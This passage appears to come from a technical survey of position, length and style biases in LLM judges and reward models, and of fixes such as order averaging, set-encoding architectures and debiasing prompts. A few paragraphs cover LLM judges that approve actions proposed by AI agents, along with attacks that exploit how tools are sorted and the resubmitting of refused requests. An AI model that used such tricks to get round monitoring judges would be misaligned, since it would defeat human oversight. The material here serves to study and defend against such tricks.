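$$J(g(Tx), c) = J(g(x), c)$$

for any judge J. If the judge varies between runs, its verdicts have the same probabilities for every version. Nobody has to test the judge to know this, and each verdict still takes only one call.

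Hiding a feature from judges doesn't guarantee that their verdicts are unaffected by traces of it elsewhere in the item, such as clues to the author's identity in an anonymous paper. Experiments in which only some reviewers see the authors' names can't measure the effect of these clues, because all the reviewers read the same text.

Removing a feature can also remove content, such as the indentation in a Python program. One compromise for an informative feature is to reveal it later. For example, a referee can record a verdict without seeing the author's name, then see the name and explain any change to the verdict.

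A language model could rewrite every answer in the same style, which would standardise much more than a simple program can. But the guarantee would no longer apply, since the model may turn two paraphrases of one answer into different texts. The model may also drop a hedge or add a claim, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

However, the rule that produces a standard order may favour someone. In the benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied, attackers' tools have names that begin with a capital letter and legitimate tools have lower-case names. Computers usually sort capitals first, so sorting by name puts the attacker's tool at the top of every list. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with a sorted list and 118 with a reverse-sorted one.

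Bounite and Iklassov recommend shuffling the items with a method that depends only on their contents and a secret random key, so the judge receives the same order however the items were arranged when submitted. That order is still arbitrary. They asked seven LLM judges whether to allow 98 actions proposed by AI agents. The decision under one fixed order differed from the decision under most other orders on 2% to 48% of the proposals, depending on the judge.

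### Averaging over versions

Instead of choosing one order, an evaluator can have the judge consider every order and average the results. With k options there are k! orders. Let J(πx) be the probability that a particular option wins when the options are in order π. The average is

$$\bar J(x) = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\pi} J(\pi x).$$

This average is the same for every starting order. If someone first rearranges the options by σ, the sum becomes

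$$\frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\pi} J(\pi\sigma x).$$

As π runs through all k! rearrangements, πσ also takes each of them exactly once, so the two sums contain the same terms in a different order.

Averaging verdicts over every order of the options takes two calls for two options but 120 for five. Averaging over rotations takes only k calls for k options, but gives a weaker guarantee because the result can still depend on the starting order. For example, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while those of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC, which may have a different average.

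Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of two answers removes the effect of order, but it can't always restore the judge's ability to tell the answers apart. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by d, and the judge adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. If its choices follow a logistic curve, it picks A with probability σ(d + b) when A is first and σ(d − b) when A is second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

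| Quality difference d | Position bonus b | A first | A second | Average | No position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.426 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.731 |

In the first row, the average is almost what an unbiased judge would give. In the second, A is much better than B, but the average is hardly higher than for the close pair in the first row. The judge has become invariant to order but has lost most of its responsiveness to quality.

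The average still leans towards the better answer, so enough calls would identify it. With equal numbers of calls in each order, the biased judge in the second row needs about six and a half times as many calls as an unbiased one to be equally sure. If the judge always picks the answer it considers more probable, extra calls don't help, because it picks whichever answer comes first and the average is an exact tie.

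An evaluator who can see the judge's probabilities can do better by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. These are d + b and d − b, so their average is d, which again gives 0.731. This works exactly only if position adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, and the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

Averaging the probabilities has one general guarantee, that the log loss of the averaged probability is never greater than the average of the separate losses. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. Karim and Chlon (2026) derive the guarantee from the shape of the logarithm in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*. In the second row of the table, if A is the right answer, the separate losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07, while the averaged probability has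 a loss of 0.60. Averaging is therefore better than picking an order at random, but it doesn't remove the bias, since an unbiased judge would have a loss of 0.31.

### Abstaining when versions disagree

An evaluator can also accept a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders. In the logistic model, if the two calls are independent, the chances of agreeing on A and agreeing on B have the ratio

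$$\frac{P(\text{A both times})}{P(\text{B both times})} = e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}.$$

The position bonus b cancels out, so in this model position bias reduces the number of accepted verdicts but not their accuracy. With d = 1, 88% of accepted verdicts favour A whether b is 0 or 3, but the judge gives the same verdict twice in 61% of cases if b is 0 and in only 13% if b is 3.

Bounite and Iklassov tested a stricter version on the 98 proposed actions. Each judge saw the evidence in three random orders and returned a decision only if it reached the same one all three times. They then repeated this with three other orders. With one order per decision, two evaluations contradicted each other on 3% to 47% of proposals, depending on the judge. Requiring three matching decisions lowered this to between 0% and 2%.

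The three steadiest judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2-Horizon-375B, abstained on 5% to 11% of proposals, few enough for a person to review. The other four abstained on 38% to 65%. For the steadiest three, accepting a majority of the three decisions cut abstentions to at most 1%, with contradictions on 2% to 5% of proposals.

The orders have to stay fixed for each request. If the system drew new ones every time, someone could resubmit a refused request until it was approved. Agreement does not show that a decision is right. The proposals had no reference decisions, so this test measured only consistency.

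### Models that read options as a set

Designers can change a transformer's position encoding and causal mask so that the order of the options doesn't affect its output, while the order of words within each option still does. The user has to mark which pieces of text are options.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, number the words of every option from the same starting point, so if the question takes up positions 0 to 5, every option begins at position 6. With this change alone, the model couldn't tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", so they also stop words in one option from attending directly to words in another. They prove that the resulting model gives the same output for every order of the options.

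The model needs further training to work with these changes. The researchers adapted five small models and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2B with its usual design averaged 56.3% accuracy, but it answered only 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. A majority vote over all orders scored 59.6%. The order-independent version, after the same training, scored 65.0% in a single run.

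The new design beat the usual one with random orders in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and beat the majority vote in 16. Egressy and Stühmer conclude that no trade-off is necessary. That seems fair for average accuracy on these questions, but the method needs access to the model's weights, and it needs slower 32-bit arithmetic because rounding errors can otherwise bring back small effects of order. Judging two long answers may also be harder. The options can't carry labels such as A and B, because these would reintroduce an order, so the judge needs another way to name its choice.

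In 2024, Wang and colleagues developed PINE, a method that needs no extra training. Each answer can attend to the others in both directions, and the model treats whichever answer it is processing as the last one. It orders the other answers by how much attention they receive when position is ignored, placing those that receive the most closest to the answer being processed. An early version added up the attention over all the words of an answer without dividing by its length, which replaced position bias with length bias.

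PINE raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of paired answers, for eight of nine models and lowered it by about a point for the ninth. The reported gains on reasoning questions were often 8 to 10 points, but the comparison seems too favourable to PINE. Wang and colleagues compared it with the same models judging answers in shuffled order, which should score about halfway between always listing the right answer first and always listing it second. For Llama-3-8B on reasoning questions, those two fixed orders scored 80.3% and 66.0%, so the shuffled order should have scored about 73%, but it scored 65.3%. PINE scored 73.4%, 8.1 points above the shuffled score but almost exactly the average of the two fixed orders.

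For Llama-3-70B, PINE scored 3.5 points above that average, so the method may still help some models beyond removing the bias. With two answers, it took about twice as long as normal judging. With 20 documents, it took eight times as long and was 2.0 points less accurate at answering questions.

### Why ordinary training keeps surface cues

Ordinary training rewards correct labels however a model arrives at them, and Karim and Chlon measure the resulting incentive to use surface cues by counting bits. Imagine describing a set of n labels by writing down a rule and then correcting the rule's mistakes. Let Y be the label, G the surface cue and Z everything else in the input. A rule that ignores the cue may be shorter to write down, but the corrections take

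$$n \times I(Y; G \mid Z)$$

more bits, where I is the information about the label that the cue adds to the rest of the input. The saving from a shorter rule is fixed, and the cost of ignoring the cue grows with the number of labels. So with enough data, the shortest description uses any cue that predicts the labels at all.

For example, suppose the longer answer wins 70% of votes and the model has no other evidence. Knowing which answer is longer then saves about 0.12 bits per vote, or about 1,200 bits over 10,000 votes. A rule such as "add a bonus for length" takes far fewer bits to describe. Collecting more votes of the same kind increases the saving. Neural networks don't literally minimise description length, but training pushes them in the same direction.

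Data augmentation adds a second version of each training item that differs in an irrelevant feature but has the same label, so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Consistency training also penalizes the model when its outputs on the two versions differ. The labels are still necessary, because a model that gave every item the same score would avoid this penalty.

Karim and Chlon compared the two methods on a model that predicts the effects of a robot's movements. A programmer can write a command to a robot arm as a target position or a change from the current position. The table shows how often the model picked the action that would reach a goal.

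| Training | Usual notation | Other notation | Lowest agreement between notations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notation only | 53.1% | 15.4% | −0.18 |
| Both notations | 44.3% | 40.1% | 0.78 |
| Both notations, with a penalty for disagreement | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.995 |

Agreement here is 1 if the two predictions point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Augmentation recovered most of the performance lost in the other notation. The penalty mainly fixed the worst disagreements and probably had little effect on average performance, since results varied by about four points between training runs. A developer choosing between the two methods for a reward model would also have to decide whether rare large disagreements matter, although the models tested here aren't judges.

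### What a fall in accuracy means

If accuracy falls after a developer makes a judge give the same verdict on two versions of an item, the versions may not have been equivalent. For example, a referee trained to give the same verdict on a paper as on its abstract can use only what both reveal, so it has to ignore the methods section.

Karim and Chlon prove a general form of this. Let R(v) be the lowest log loss that any judge could achieve from version v alone. The loss of an invariant judge then satisfies

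$$R_{\text{invariant}} \geq \max_v R(v).$$

An invariant judge can't do better than the best possible judge of the least informative version. If some versions are more informative than others, enforcing invariance lowers the best achievable performance, whatever the training method.

Under their test, a developer should accept a proposed invariance only if disagreement between the versions clearly falls and the confidence interval for the change in accuracy rules out more than a small drop.

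A fall in accuracy is evidence against the invariance, but it isn't conclusive. If the labels come from people who favour long answers, a reward model that learns to ignore length will match those labels less often, even if it judges quality better. A court that excludes an unlawfully obtained confession knowingly accepts some loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also fall because training went badly. Given the arm's current position, the two robot notations carry almost exactly the same information, yet training on both lowered the success rate in the usual notation from 53.1% to 44.3%.

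### Training reward models on paired edits

A reward model trained only on harmless edits may learn to ignore changes that matter, as the older text classifiers did when trained on synonyms. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore also trains on edits that do matter. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach invariance, Crome also trains the reward model on the ties described earlier, in which neither answer addresses the question.

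If Δ is the difference between the rewards of two answers, a pair with a preferred answer adds −ln σ(Δ) to the training loss, which falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. A tie adds

$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

Pairing answers with the wrong question creates ties without any rewriting. The developers could have used paraphrases instead, but a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and the model would then learn to ignore a real difference.

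On RewardBench, *Crome* scored 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. These scores are for a model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. Across six combinations of base model and training method, *Crome* always beat RRM on safety and reasoning, but it did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six and on difficult chat in three.

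It also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless edit. But those edits lowered its accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its advantage on edited answers therefore comes from its higher accuracy on unedited answers, rather than from being less sensitive to the edits.

A later method, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses edits to decide how much weight each training pair gets. It applies simple rules to neutralise the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer, then measures how much the edit changes the reward model's preference. If the preference changes a lot, the original pair gets less weight, down to a tenth of the normal amount. The reward model never trains on the edited answer, so a faulty edit can't teach it a false label, though it can reduce the weight of a good example.

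They tested this on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is written in the more elaborate style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one, with almost no change on easy pairs. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from preferring the more elaborate wrong answers to showing no preference. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model did worse overall than with no weighting. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes alter useful content or leave part of the cue in place.

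*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a separate model to try to reconstruct the question from the answer, and treats success as a sign that the answer addresses the question. The method uses no edits during the reward model's training. With the reconstruction signal, the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. This gain doesn't by itself show that the model became more invariant.

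### Adjusting scores afterwards

An evaluator who can't change the judge can adjust its results. Some chatbot rankings do this for length and style. The evaluator fits a model such as

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{X beats Y})}{P(\text{Y beats X})} = \theta_X - \theta_Y + \gamma \,(\ell_X - \ell_Y),$$

where θ is each system's strength, ℓ is the length of its answer in hundreds of words and γ is the effect of length. The ranking then uses only the strengths, which estimate how the systems would compare if their answers were equally long.

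Adjusting for length by regression requires no extra calls to the judge, but the length coefficient γ can include more than the judge's bias. Suppose each extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning because the judge likes long answers, and another 0.5 because the extra words contain useful warnings and explanations. The regression can estimate only the total, so it estimates γ as 0.8. If X's answers are a hundred words longer than Y's and otherwise no better, X wins 69% of comparisons. Removing only the judge's bias would lower this to 62%. The regression lowers it to 50% because it also removes X's credit for the useful content.

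Adding quality scores to the regression would help only if the scores captured thoroughness and didn't share the judge's bias. It is better to measure the bias directly by padding some answers without adding content and seeing how the verdicts change. In the example, the evaluator would find the 0.3 this way and could subtract only that.

The method also needs the difference in length between the two systems' answers to vary from prompt to prompt. If every answer from X is a hundred words longer than the corresponding answer from Y, regression can't separate the effect of length from the difference in strength. Some newer reward models penalise length, so an evaluator who assumes that γ is positive may make the ranking worse.

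### Instructions and second looks

The simplest method is to tell the judge to ignore the irrelevant feature, which capable models don't reliably do unprompted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two kinds of instruction on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The first warned the judge about a particular bias before it read the answers. The second had the judge give a verdict as usual, critique whether that bias had influenced it, and then decide again. The table shows the average results across the three judges. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, except for position bias, where they are percentages of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was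 swapped.

| Possible source of bias | No warning | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Claims about what most people think | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Positive tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Invented citations | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Professional formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

A warning raised only 13 of the 21 separate scores and lowered seven, although the abstract calls the improvements from warnings consistent. Most of the drops were under one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 500 items per test. The second look raised 20 of the 21 scores.

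Warnings worked best against invented citations. Of the 106 items with invented citations that Claude got wrong without help, a warning corrected 62 and the second look corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude often recognised that a citation was invented but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

The tests for citations, confident wording and formatting share a serious weakness, because the suspicious feature was always attached to the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on the citation test, so the results can't show whether the instructions made the judges ignore citations or distrust them. A fair test would also include correct answers with genuine citations.

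It is also unclear why the second look helped. The researchers didn't test a second reading with no mention of bias, so the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. But an extra round doesn't always help. When a separate model trained to detect bias wrote the critiques, scores fell in five of the nine tests on kinds of bias absent from its training. Since neutral requests to reconsider can also change verdicts, an evaluator should check how many right verdicts the second look overturns as well as how many wrong ones it corrects.

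### Panels of judges

A panel averages over judges instead of versions, which reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. Seventeen independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict on 4% of items.

Real panels do much worse. Ba and colleagues examined panels of 5 to 17 language models on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. A panel of 17 was wrong on 23% of general-knowledge questions with known answers. Seventeen independent judges would be wrong that often only if each was right about 59% of the time. Language models often learn from similar data and human preferences, so they can make the same mistakes.

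Voting also does not remove a position bias that the judges share, such as a preference for the first answer, though order effects particular to each judge tend to cancel out. An evaluator can remove much of the shared bias without collecting more judgements by showing half the panel the answers in one order and half in the other. This method cannot remove a length bias, because the longer answer is longer in both orders.

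Disagreement within a panel can still show which verdicts need checking. Ba and colleagues compute a risk score for each item from how divided the panel is, how poorly each judge's confidence matches what the other judges would predict, and how much swapping the answers or changing the instructions affects the verdict. The score doesn't require correct labels. Keeping only the lowest-risk half of the items reduced the error rate on the general-knowledge questions from 23% to 6%. The best simpler measure of uncertainty reduced it to 8%, so the additional information helped a little.

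The score also works when a panel is confident, but it can't detect a mistake that every judge makes in the same way under every condition. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice that an answer hasn't followed its instructions, the five-judge panel was wrong on 37% of items. In the half of items with the safest scores, the panel was still wrong on 24%.
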